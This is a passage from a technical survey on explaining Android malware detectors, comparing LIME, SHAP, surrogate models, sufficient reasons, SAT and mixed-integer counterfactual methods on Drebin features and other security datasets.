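Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the best-known local surrogate, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Their version for text treats a document as a set of words that are present or absent, so it carries over directly to an app described by strings:

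1. Make N altered copies of the app. Each keeps a random selection of the app's strings, and the number of strings kept is also random.
2. Submit every copy z to the detector and record its output f(z).
3. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original app x and σ is a chosen width.
4. Select K strings with Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero.
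5. Fit a linear function g of these K strings that makes Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. The weight in step 3 has the same form as the RBF kernel, but σ is a parameter of the explanation and is unrelated to the detector's γ.

LIME queries the detector N times per app, regardless of the training set's size. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with N = 5,000 in under three seconds on a laptop.

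They also explained an RBF-kernel SVM that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words LIME weighted most heavily included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The SVM had learned a shortcut like the one that the address play.google.com revealed in the Drebin experiment. LIME exposed it without needing a list of feature weights from the SVM.

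### Choices that change LIME's answer

The three-feature detector from the section on gradients shows the effect of the width σ. The app contains SMS and NET, so only four copies are possible. Their scores are 0.632 with both strings, 0.383 with only SMS, 0 with only NET and 0 with neither. The table shows the coefficients if LIME uses each copy once and fits a linear function with a constant.

| Weight factor for each deleted string | SMS | NET |
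|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (very small σ) | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.166 |
| 1 (very large σ) | 0.508 | 0.124 |

With a very small σ, each coefficient is the drop in score from deleting that string alone. With a very large σ, the coefficients equal the Shapley values for the empty-app baseline, but this is guaranteed only for apps with two strings. With KernelSHAP's weights, they equal the Shapley values for any number of strings. LAUNCH gets no coefficient at any σ, because the app lacks that string and so does every copy.

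For real apps, σ also determines how many of the queries are useful. Consider an app with 100 strings, where every number of kept strings is equally likely. Only about one copy in nine has at most ten strings deleted. With σ² = 10 and D² equal to the number of deleted strings, a copy with 50 deleted strings has a weight of 0.007 and hardly affects the fit. A small σ therefore wastes most of the queries, while a large one makes the explanation less local.

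Another choice is how to alter the app. For tabular data, LIME draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, as *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) describes. These samples can contain strings that the app lacks, but this method works badly for rare strings. For example, one component name that identifies the SmsWatcher family occurs in 0.04% of the malicious apps in Melis and colleagues' data and in almost no benign ones. It would probably not appear in any of 5,000 samples drawn this way, so the regression could not estimate its effect. Deleting strings that the app contains is therefore better for Drebin features.

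The surrogate can also be fitted to the detector's output on different scales. Ribeiro and colleagues fit the class probability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that one could fit the logit, or log-odds, instead. The logit suits a linear function better because both are unbounded, but the coefficients then no longer describe changes in probability. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn, 2019) treats LIME as one member of a family of surrogates built from interchangeable parts. A report of "LIME attributions" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the sampling method, N, σ and K.

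### How well a linear model fits

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be able to match the detector faithfully if the detector is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the detector on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the detector's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

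In the three-feature example with equal weights, LIME's linear fit has an R² of 0.95 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 5, R² falls to 0.67 because the score is close to 1 when both strings are present and close to 0 otherwise. LIME then gives each string about 0.50 and predicts 0.75 for the app, whose score is 1. Nothing in these reasonable-looking attributions shows that each string has almost no effect without the other.

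*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found a similar decline with neural networks on five data sets. As the networks gained layers, the R² of linear surrogates fell quickly, and the R² of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers. Neural decision trees, which can represent smooth curves, kept a high R² even for the most complex networks. However, they are harder to read than a short list of coefficients.

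Fidelity also depends on where you measure it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 new samples within a fixed radius of the input and reports the typical difference between the two models' probabilities. A larger radius generally makes it harder for a linear surrogate to match the original model.

Lu and Thing (2021), in *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?*, tested LIME on an RBF-kernel SVM with Drebin features. They used equal numbers of malicious and benign apps and gave each string a numerical weight, higher for rarer strings. They then added permissions to malicious apps until the SVM classified them as benign, and counted how many of the added permissions each method identified as contributing to the wrong decision. As they raised the share of added permissions that a method had to identify, LIME still did well, while SHAP's results soon fell to zero. This test favours methods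 that give many features a positive value, and SHAP gave most features zero. Some of the added permissions may not have helped the app evade detection, so a zero was not necessarily a mistake.

### LIME and SHAP on hardware Trojans

The clearest recent comparison of running times comes from research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in chips. Whitten and colleagues trained classifiers to find the logic gates that belong to a Trojan, using five features per gate, such as the number of steps to the nearest output. Their test set contained 11,392 gates, of which 72 were malicious. Most of the explanations are for an XGBoost model with 100 trees.

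| | LIME | SHAP (TreeSHAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per gate | 24.4 ms | 1.10 ms |
| Time for 11,392 gates | 278 s | 13 s |

LIME was slower because it queried the model on 1,000 altered versions of each gate, while TreeSHAP computed its explanations directly from the trees. This speed advantage therefore applies to forests and boosted trees but not to an RBF-kernel SVM, which TreeSHAP cannot explain.

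LIME and SHAP often ranked the features of the same gate differently, with an average rank correlation per gate of 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement may come from the units. LIME fitted probabilities, while SHAP's values must be in log-odds, because the leading feature's average absolute value was 4.1, which is impossible for a probability. The methods also measure different things, since LIME describes the model near the gate and SHAP divides the difference between the gate's output and an average output among the features.

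LIME and SHAP also disagreed about a random forest, even though its SHAP values are in probabilities. LIME ranked the distance to the next memory element first for 98.5% of the gates. In SHAP, the distance to the nearest output had the largest average value (0.156, against 0.127 for the distance to the next memory element). With only five features, an analyst can read both lists in full, but on Drebin data a similar disagreement could change which strings she sees.

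Whitten and colleagues also estimated gradients by increasing each feature by 0.01, which took 1.9 seconds for all gates. The features are whole numbers, so a step this small will rarely cross a threshold in a tree and usually change nothing.

### An SVM in place of a random forest

Melis and colleagues used a global surrogate to apply Gradient×Input to a random forest. They took the idea from evasion attacks, which had used smooth substitutes to obtain slopes for detectors that have none. The procedure has four steps:

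1. Train the forest on 60,000 apps drawn at random from the Drebin data.
2. Replace the labels of these apps with the forest's predictions.
3. Train an RBF-kernel SVM on the relabelled apps.
4. Compute Gradient×Input for the SVM and report it as the explanation of the forest.

The experiment ran five times with different random draws. Each run used threefold cross-validation to choose the number of trees, from 5 to 30 in steps of 5. On average, the SVM agreed with the forest on more than 99% of the apps left out of training.

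Three apps illustrate the results. Melis and colleagues print each score as support for the app's true class. They print the forest's probabilities as 0.77%, 0.3% and 0.9%, but these values make sense only as 0.77, 0.3 and 0.9. A forest that gave the true class a probability of 0.77% would have misclassified the app, and they report that it was classified correctly. The table converts all figures so that higher values mean malware.

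| App | Linear SVM, score | Forest, probability of malware | Surrogate SVM, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign app that uses text messages | +0.17 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| malware from the SmsWatcher family | +0.99 | 0.30 | −1.43 |
| malware from the Plankton family | +2.75 | 0.90 | +1.32 |

As the first section described, the linear SVM and the forest disagreed about the benign app and SmsWatcher. Both detected Plankton, and the surrogate agreed with the forest on all three apps. These are the surrogate's five largest attributions for each app:

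| Benign app | SmsWatcher | Plankton |
|---|---|---|
| permission SEND_SMS, +25.8% | permission SEND_SMS, +14.0% | intent LAUNCHER, −2.8% |
| intent LAUNCHER, −18.5% | intent LAUNCHER, −13.7% | permission INSTALL_SHORTCUT, +2.2% |
| permission READ_CONTACTS, −10.2% | intent SMS_RECEIVED, +8.4% | permission ACCESS_WIFI_STATE, +1.8% |
| call printStackTrace(), +7.9% | permission RECEIVE_SMS, −8.0% | call getNetworkOperator(), +1.7% |
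| restricted call sendTextMessage(), +7.8% | call Uri.withAppendedPath(), −7.0% | call createPersonInMyContactsGroup(), −1.6% |

For the benign app, SEND_SMS is also the linear SVM's leading feature, at 26.9%. Melis and colleagues credit the negative values for the forest's correct decision, such as the −4.4% for the permission INTERNET in the surrogate, where it counts as used. In the linear SVM, where it counts as requested, INTERNET has +4.3%. However, the surrogate's eight largest attributions add up to about +13%, and the rest amount to at most 15% in absolute value, so the total would be only about −2% even if all the rest were negative. The list does not show why the app was classified as benign, because Gradient×Input attributions do not add up to the score.

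The surrogate's top features for SmsWatcher do not include the three component names that the linear SVM relied on (9.7% each). The surrogate is an SVM trained on the forest's labels, and the forest labeled this app benign, so those labels provided little basis for learning the names as signs of malware. In this case, the surrogate offers a plausible explanation for the forest's mistake, which is that the messaging features were not enough for the forest to classify the app as malware.

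The Plankton app has no dominant feature. Its eight largest attributions make up 15% of the total, compared with 67% for SmsWatcher and 85% for the benign app. Melis and colleagues say both detectors recognised the family's web communication and related actions, but a list of five or ten strings leaves out most of what the surrogate used.

### What 99% agreement leaves open

The 99% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because so few of the apps are malware. Each test set contained 66,944 apps, of which about 2,960 were malicious. If the surrogate and the forest disagreed on 1% of the apps, they would disagree on 669. If all of these were malicious, the surrogate would differ from the forest on 23% of the malware. A model that called every app benign would agree with the forest on about 96% of the apps, assuming the forest flags about as many apps as are malicious.

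The worst case is unlikely, since some of the disagreements probably concern benign apps. Melis and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two classes, which would settle this. Lu and Thing give such figures for a similar surrogate, an RBF-kernel SVM that imitated BERT, a neural language model they had trained to detect malware. The SVM flagged 99.84% of the apps that BERT flagged and 0.29% of those that BERT classified as benign. Lu and Thing do not say whether these apps were new or the ones used to train the SVM.

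Even perfect agreement on labels would not guarantee the same attributions, as the three detectors for the two-feature rule in the first section showed.

Duplicated features cause the same problem in real data. Drebin lists the call sendTextMessage() both as a restricted call and as a suspicious one. The two features occur in the same share of benign apps (1.77%) and of malicious apps (34.73%), so they almost certainly occur in the same apps. For the benign app above, the surrogate gives them 7.75% and 7.65%. The forest's trees might test only one of them, but its labels would be the same whichever one they tested, so an SVM trained on those labels cannot show which one it was.

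Labels also leave out the forest's confidence. Apps with malware probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, so the surrogate does not learn that the forest was less sure of the first. The scores of the three apps suggest that this matters. The forest gave SmsWatcher a higher probability of malware than the benign app (0.30 against 0.23), but the surrogate gave it a much lower score (−1.43 against −0.10). If both scores come from the same run, the surrogate ranks the two apps in the opposite order. Gradient×Input explains the slopes of the surrogate's score, and agreement on labels does not test those slopes.

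Melis and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that nonlinear SVMs may approximate random forests reliably under certain assumptions, but they say researchers still need to find out how the choice of surrogate affects the explanations. An analyst who has the forest can now use TreeSHAP instead of a surrogate. The SVM surrogate is still useful for methods that need gradients, including the evasion attacks that inspired the approach.

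### Decision trees as surrogates

A surrogate can also be a single decision tree, which people can read if it is small enough. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present Trustee, a program that extracts such trees from classifiers of network traffic. Trustee labels the training data with the classifier's predictions and trains a tree on part of a random sample. It tests the tree on the rest of the sample, adds to the training data the cases where the tree and the classifier disagreed, and trains again. After repeating this for a number of rounds (50 is suggested), it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity to the classifier and prunes it to the k branches that handle the most cases.

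Trustee repeats the whole process, ten times by default, and returns the tree that agrees most with the others, because each result depends on the random samples. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without this step, most trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of cases.

In one example, a random forest recognised 13 kinds of network attack with precision and recall above 99%. A decision tree trained to imitate it had a fidelity of 0.99 but 899 nodes, far too many to read. Pruned to three branches, the tree picked out every case of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal parts of its memory, with a single test on the largest packet the server sent back. With this feature removed, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed cases almost as well. The attacker in the training data had never closed the connection between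 requests, which inflated both values.

Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after the first successful reply. The forest detected none of them. The tree had led the researchers to this weakness, but it did not predict the result, because the new attacks had packets of about the same size as the old ones and the tree's first test would still have flagged them. The tree's fidelity to the forest was 0.99 on the original data, but it did not hold for traffic that differed from that data.

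Another example shows even more clearly that a tree can match a model's labels without using all the inputs the model relies on. A neural network distinguished encrypted VPN connections from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each. Trustee found a tree with three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that reproduced every one of the network's decisions on the test data. To check whether the network relied on only these bytes, Jacobs and colleagues changed them in the VPN samples to look like those of other traffic. If it had, it would have misclassified all the VPN samples, but its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network could use many redundant clues in the packet headers, and the tree needed only three of them to give the same answers.

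The tree was still useful because it pointed to the headers, where the two kinds of traffic had been recorded in different formats. Trustee's trees are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses to test than for describing what the black box uses.

Security researchers still use this approach. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) combines it with LIME in a detector of unknown network attacks. LIME explains single decisions of a random forest, and a surrogate tree describes the forest as a whole.

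A surrogate of the same type as the detector can come closer. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies how outsiders can copy a model by querying it, found that trees and forests are easier to copy with models of the same type. It also notes that one decision tree can reproduce a forest exactly, and sometimes more compactly, because large forests contain redundant trees. Such a copy gives the same output as the forest for every input, including feature combinations that no file in the data contains, so duplicated features can't hide a difference between the two. But an exact copy of a malware detector may still be far too large to read, as even the inexact 899-node tree was.

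## Which features settle a decision, and which changes would reverse it?

Even when a random forest is too large to read, an analyst can still explain each of its decisions exactly with sufficient reasons and counterfactuals. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and a counterfactual is the smallest change that reverses it. Attributions don't provide such guarantees. If SMS and NET each get a Shapley value of 0.375, an analyst knows how the method divided the score, but not whether the app would still be classified as malware if its other strings were different.

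### Sufficient reasons

Let v be an app and c the detector's decision for it. A set S of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on S gets the same decision:

for all x: if xⱼ = vⱼ for every j in S, then the decision for x is c

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer guarantee the decision if any feature were removed. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) developed a theory of sufficient reasons by treating a classifier as a logical function of its features. Other papers call these reasons abductive explanations or PI-explanations.

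The table applies the definition to the rule under which an app is malicious only if it has both SMS and NET.

| Features present | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Minimal changes that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | malicious | SMS and NET present | delete SMS, or delete NET |
| SMS only | benign | NET absent | add NET |
| NET only | benign | SMS absent | add SMS |
| neither | benign | SMS absent, or NET absent | add both |

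The app with neither feature has two sufficient reasons for its benign classification, because the absence of either feature is enough. If the four possible apps are equally common, each absence has a Shapley value of −0.125, but this value does not show that either absence alone is enough.

The sets of features in the last column are contrastive explanations. Each shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason, so if changing one feature is enough to reverse a decision, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason for the decision.

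A set S of features is sufficient for a linear detector's decision if the decision stays the same when every feature outside S takes the value that most favours the opposite decision. Checking this only requires adding up the weights. An app lacks hundreds of thousands of the strings that Drebin uses as features, and many of them have negative weights, which favour a benign verdict. A sufficient reason for a malicious verdict will therefore usually include the absence of many strings as well as the presence of a few.

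### Encoding a forest for a SAT solver

The addition does not work for a forest, because the value of a feature that turns one tree towards benign may turn another towards malicious. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, used a SAT solver instead. This is a program that either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that there are none. For Drebin features, the formula has these parts:

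1. One variable per string, which is true if the app contains the string.
2. For each path in each tree, the rule "if the conditions on this path hold, the tree votes for the class at its leaf".
3. The condition that each tree votes for exactly one class.
4. The condition that the class opposite to the actual decision wins the vote.
5. The app's own values for the features in S.

A solution to this formula is a counterexample, an input that agrees with the app on S but gets the opposite decision. If the formula has no solution, S is sufficient. To find a sufficient reason, one starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, restoring a feature if the solver finds a counterexample without it. This takes one solver call per feature. The result depends on the order in which the features are dropped and need not be the shortest reason. Finding the shortest one is a harder optimisation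 problem, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the encoding with three small trees that predict heart disease. With the features renamed, the trees could belong to a malware detector:

- Tree 1 votes malicious if the app has SMS and NET.
- Tree 2 votes malicious if the app lacks LAUNCH and has BOOT (it starts when the phone restarts).
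- Tree 3 tests LAUNCH. If LAUNCH is present, the tree votes malicious if the app has SMS, and if LAUNCH is absent, it votes malicious if the app has NET.

Trees 1 and 3 vote malicious for an app with only SMS and NET. Dropping BOOT and LAUNCH leaves the formula without a solution, because these two trees vote malicious whatever values BOOT and LAUNCH take. Dropping SMS or NET as well produces a counterexample, so the sufficient reason is the presence of SMS and NET. The absence of LAUNCH is not part of it, even though the app's path includes a test on LAUNCH in two of the three trees.

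The encoding counts one vote per tree. Scikit-learn's forests average probabilities instead, so Izza and Marques-Silva modified the library for their experiments. Encoding averaged probabilities or boosted trees requires a formula that can also add numbers. For boosted trees, researchers have used MaxSAT solvers, which give each optional condition a weight for its importance and search for the solution that satisfies the greatest total weight.

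An explanation that fixes a numerical feature, such as file size, at one exact value can be too narrow to be useful. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) therefore allows a range of values for each feature, though this doesn't help when a feature can only be zero or one.

### How large a forest the solvers can handle

Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a given set S of features is a sufficient reason for a forest's decision is Dᴾ-complete. Problems in the class Dᴾ require showing that one thing does not exist and that another does. Here, S must have no counterexample, but removing any feature from S must allow one. An algorithm that is fast on every forest is therefore unlikely to exist.

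The proof takes an arbitrary logical formula that is true if at least one of n conjunctions holds, and turns it into a forest. The forest has one tree for each conjunction, which votes 1 if the conjunction holds and 0 otherwise, plus n − 1 trees that always vote 1. Of these 2n − 1 trees, a majority votes 1 exactly when at least one conjunction holds. Explaining the forest's decisions is therefore as hard as finding the minimal conditions that make the formula true, a problem already known to be Dᴾ-complete.

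Most practical cases were much easier than the worst case. Izza and Marques-Silva explained decisions made by forests of 100 trees, between 3 and 8 levels deep, on 32 data sets with 4 to 64 features. Each explanation took less than one second on average on all but three data sets, and 0.11 seconds on Spambase, a set of e-mails with 57 features. Anchor, a heuristic that searches for approximately sufficient conditions by sampling, took 14 times as long on average over all the data sets.

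These data sets all have far fewer features than Drebin. But as with TreeSHAP, features that none of the trees use can be ignored, so the difficulty depends more on the number and depth of the trees than on the number of features.

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) presents a method for computing all the sufficient reasons for a decision instead of one. The method converts the whole forest into a logical circuit and combines the trees' votes with a sorting network, which orders the votes so that the middle output shows the majority. It then derives the reasons from a more restricted form of the circuit. Building that form took up to 53 minutes per class in tests on 19 data sets, with at most 34 features and trees at most four levels deep.

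On a set of radar measurements with 34 features, a forest of only 16 trees had an average of 761 sufficient reasons per decision. An analyst who gets one reason from a SAT solver may therefore see one of hundreds, and which one she sees depends on the order in which the program dropped features. She can instead look for the features that all the reasons share, because changing any one of them alone can reverse the decision. Such features were common in these tests, where the average number of feature changes needed to reverse a decision was below two on every data set.

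### Counterfactuals for a forest

If every change to a zero-or-one feature is equally hard to make, the smallest counterfactual flips the features in a shortest contrastive explanation. In software, some changes are harder than others, so one usually wants the easiest set of changes that reverses the decision. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) wrote this search as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The original purpose was to measure how easily an attacker could evade a detector.

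For a malicious app v with Drebin features, let xⱼ be 1 if the changed app contains string j, and let z_{tℓ} be 1 if it ends in leaf ℓ of tree t. The program is:

minimise Σⱼ cⱼ |xⱼ − vⱼ|

subject to

- Σ_ℓ z_{tℓ} = 1 for every tree t
- z_{tℓ} ≤ xⱼ if the path to leaf ℓ requires string j
- z_{tℓ} ≤ 1 − xⱼ if the path requires its absence
- (1/T) Σₜ Σ_ℓ p_{tℓ} z_{tℓ} ≤ θ − ε

Here cⱼ is the cost of changing string j, p_{tℓ} is the output at the leaf, θ is the detection threshold and ε is a small margin. Because vⱼ is a known constant, |xⱼ − vⱼ| equals xⱼ if the app lacks the string and 1 − xⱼ if the app has it, so the cost is linear. The path constraints force each tree to use the leaf that the changed app would reach. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the optimisation program can minimise any linear objective, so a high cⱼ can represent a change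 that would require rewriting part of the malware.

When the solver finishes, it has proved that no smaller change would reverse the decision. Heuristic searches give no such proof. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes they find can be more than ten times as large as the smallest one that would work. An analyst relying on such an answer would think the decision much harder to reverse than it is.

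In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) reformulated the mixed-integer program and solved it within seconds on large forests. Khouna and colleagues compared it with other exact methods on ten data sets, including a phishing-website data set with 30 features. Constraint programming, which rules out impossible values for each variable as it searches, performed best overall. MaxSAT worked particularly well for forests that count votes, and the mixed-integer program remained competitive for some forests that average probabilities.

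### Why the RBF-kernel SVM is harder

To find which changes would reverse an SVM's decision, one looks for the nearest input whose score lies on the other side of 0. In a linear SVM with zero-or-one features, where every change counts equally, one can make the changes one at a time, starting with those that lower the score most, until the decision changes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi, 2022) shows that a mixed-integer program still finds the exact answer when some features are fixed or depend on each other.

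An RBF-kernel SVM's score rises near malicious support vectors and falls near benign ones, so the inputs it classifies as benign can form several separate regions. A step-by-step search for the nearest benign input may therefore find the closest point in one region when another region is closer, or find no benign input.

A small SVM shows how this happens. Suppose there are three training apps: a malicious one with only string A, a malicious one with only string B, and a benign one with both. With γ = ln 4, each differing string divides the similarity by four. The SVM that separates these apps with the widest margin gives these scores:

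| Strings present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.82 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| both | −1 |

The detector classifies an app with neither of two strings as malware, but would classify it as benign if both were added. Adding either string alone raises the malware score, and the score's slope is also positive in both features. A search that accepts only steps that lower the score therefore never leaves its starting point and reports no counterfactual.

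Trying all small changes avoids this trap. An app with 100 strings allows 100 single deletions and 4,950 paired deletions, which a program can score quickly. Additions are much harder to cover, because 545,000 strings form about 150 billion pairs. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, Spooner, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) describe a search that converges to the best counterfactual for arbitrary scores. They also prove that deciding whether one exists at all is NP-complete in their setting, so a guaranteed answer may take far too long.

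The same problem arises when identifying sufficient reasons for an RBF-kernel SVM's decision. A set of features is sufficient only if no combination of values for the remaining features would reverse the decision, and a local search that finds no reversal does not prove that none exists.

### Combinations that no app can have

A sufficient reason holds for every combination of zeros and ones in the other features, including many combinations that no app can have. For example, no app in the Drebin data uses a permission without requesting it. Other combinations describe broken programs, such as an app that still calls a function but no longer requests the permission it needs. Adding component names or addresses usually doesn't break an app.

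Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require a sufficient reason to guarantee the decision only for possible inputs. If κ is the constraint and φ is the formula for the decision, they explain κ → φ ("if the input is possible, the detector decides this way") instead of φ. Suppose a detector flags apps that both request and use SEND_SMS. If every combination of features is allowed, a sufficient reason must include both. If the constraint rules out apps that use a permission without requesting it, the use of SEND_SMS is enough. They proved that every reason found without the constraint contains one found with it, so constraints can shorten reasons but never force them to be longer.

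*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns the constraints as rules with no exceptions in the training data, and shows the user which rules an explanation relied on. With malware, learned rules need more caution than rules that follow from the feature definitions. A pattern may hold in every training app only because nobody has yet written malware that breaks it.

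Cooper and Amgoud (2024) found in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that constraints can also introduce misleading reasons. Suppose a detector calls an app benign exactly when it does not use SEND_SMS. An app that does not request the permission cannot use it, so "does not request SEND_SMS" becomes a sufficient reason, even though the detector never checks whether the app requests it. Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep only reasons with the widest coverage. "Does not use SEND_SMS" also covers apps that request the permission without using it, so it replaces the misleading reason. If two reasons cover exactly the same apps, they keep one. This would remove the repetition caused by duplicated features such as sendTextMessage().

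Testing for the widest coverage is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which puts it in a class believed to be harder than Dᴾ. Cooper and Amgoud's alternative takes less computation and checks a reason only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It works even for a black box, but its guarantee covers only that sample. On Drebin data, the guarantee could be very weak. If a component name occurs in only one app, its presence is a sufficient reason for that app's classification, because no other app in the sample could contradict it. Preferring wide coverage helps here too, because a reason like this covers only one app.

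Counterfactual programs can include constraints. The inequality x_used ≤ x_requested ensures that an app uses only permissions it requests, and setting xⱼ = 1 preserves a string that the malware needs. Parmentier and Vidal also exclude unusual inputs with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that isolate outliers after only a few splits. These constraints don't prove that the changed app would run, because the features record only some of the app's contents, so one has to edit the app and test it.

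In network security, reversing a detector's decision can require changes that would defeat the attack itself. In *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), a neural network classified traffic from an amplification attack, which floods a target with replies much larger than the requests that trigger them. Reversing the decision took changes to 4 of 61 features. Packet rate, duration and payload size all had to fall by nearly a factor of ten, which would have cancelled the amplification. The paper concludes that the network relies on genuine signs of attack, but it tested only one representative attack from each of two data sets, and the argument works only if no smaller change would also reverse the decision.

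There is little comparable work on malware. The survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates counterfactual search with methods developed for general graphs and molecules. *Case Study* (2024) applies formal verification to malware classifiers, but these are neural networks, so the speed of the forest methods on Drebin-sized data remains untested.

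## How can one describe what the whole detector has learned?

Counterfactuals and local attributions explain the classification of one app at a time. An RBF-kernel SVM or a random forest has no list of feature weights to sort, but one can describe the whole model by computing a local attribution for every app and summarising the results. One can also change a feature throughout the data set and measure how the scores or errors change. Both methods reduce thousands of different effects to one number per feature, which can hide important effects.

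### Averaging attributions over a class or a family

Melis and colleagues take the normalised Gradient×Input attributions r(x) and average them over a group C of apps:

r̄ⱼ = (1/|C|) Σ rⱼ(x), summed over the apps x in C

They then rank the features by the absolute value of r̄ⱼ. Because the average keeps the signs, it can be near zero for a feature that pushes half the apps towards malicious and the other half towards benign. Averaging the absolute values |rⱼ(x)| prevents this but loses the direction.

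Either average can understate a feature that matters to only a few apps. Suppose ten of the 1,000 malicious apps in a data set belong to one family, and the detector catches these ten only because they share a component name.

| Feature | Attribution in single apps | Average | Average of absolute values | Average in the small family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permission SEND_SMS | +0.10 in 500 apps of other families, 0 in the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
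| intent LAUNCHER | +0.10 in 500 apps, −0.10 in the rest | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| component name | +0.60 in the small family, 0 in the rest | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

The component name has the lowest average absolute value, far below the other two. Only the family's own average shows that the detector would miss all ten apps without the component name.

The Drebin data contain a more extreme case. The three component names that identified the SmsWatcher app each received 9.7% of the linear SVM's attribution for that app. Only about two malicious apps contain these names, so each name's average attribution over all malware would be roughly 0.004%.

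### Three detectors, seventeen groups of apps

Melis and colleagues computed separate averages for the benign apps, all the malware, and each of the 15 largest malware families, from FakeInstaller (901 apps) down to GoldDream (67). These families cover 76% of the malicious apps. The other 1,342 malicious apps, including SmsWatcher, count only towards the average for all malware.

Melis and colleagues averaged the attributions within each of Drebin's eight feature sets for the linear SVM, the RBF-kernel SVM and the random forest. Requested permissions and suspicious API calls had the most influence in identifying malware. Melis and colleagues find this reasonable, because most malware needs permissions to steal contacts or send text messages. But averaging the attributions instead of adding them up probably contributed to the result. Component names and network addresses make up nearly nine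 tenths of all the features, so an influential name is averaged with a huge number of names that have almost no influence.

The five leading features of each of the 17 groups together gave 44 different features. The families differed in how they communicate (text messages or the web), how much information they steal, and their particular component names or web addresses. For all three detectors, the attributions were concentrated on a small number of features.

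The patterns looked very similar for the three detectors, and Melis and colleagues conclude that the patterns depend more on the training data than on the learning algorithm. They judged the similarity from charts of the averages and did not calculate it. The forest's chart came from its surrogate, an RBF-kernel SVM, so two of the three charts describe the same type of model trained on nearly the same labels. That may make the forest look more like the others than it is. Averages of TreeSHAP values would be a better test because they come from the forest's own trees.

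Melis and colleagues themselves warn that averaging can understate the contribution of features that are highly relevant for only a few samples. Normalisation adds another distortion because it gives an app in a flat region of the score, where the slopes are unreliable, as much weight as any other.

### The mean absolute SHAP value

The most common global measure is the mean absolute SHAP value, the average of |φⱼ(x)| over many files. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware from 2013 to 2025, adds up these values by type of feature. Among the static features, web domains, permissions and restricted API calls consistently mattered most, though their shares changed with the age of the test apps.

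A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value can look the same for two detectors that use a feature differently. Islam and Khan (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, trained random forests on two collections of apps described by their permissions, PerMalDroid (1,168 apps) and NATICUSdroid (29,332 apps). READ_PHONE_STATE had the highest mean absolute SHAP value in both. In the NATICUSdroid forest, requesting this permission mostly pushed apps towards malicious, while in the PerMalDroid forest it pushed some apps towards malicious and others towards benign, depending on their other permissions. One has to plot the signed SHAP values of individual apps to see this difference.

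The forest trained on NATICUSdroid detected only 60% of the malware in PerMalDroid. Different uses of the same permissions may explain this, but Islam and Khan treat the SHAP values as describing the failure, not proving its cause. They compared each malicious PerMalDroid app with the NATICUSdroid training data. Of the apps the forest missed, 59% were closer to a benign app than to any malicious one, compared with 6% of those it caught.

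#### A feature that matters but scores zero

Designers often use the ranking to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that dropping a feature can be a mistake even when its SHAP value is exactly zero for every file in the data. This happens because the interventional rule scores mixtures of different files, which may not resemble any real file.

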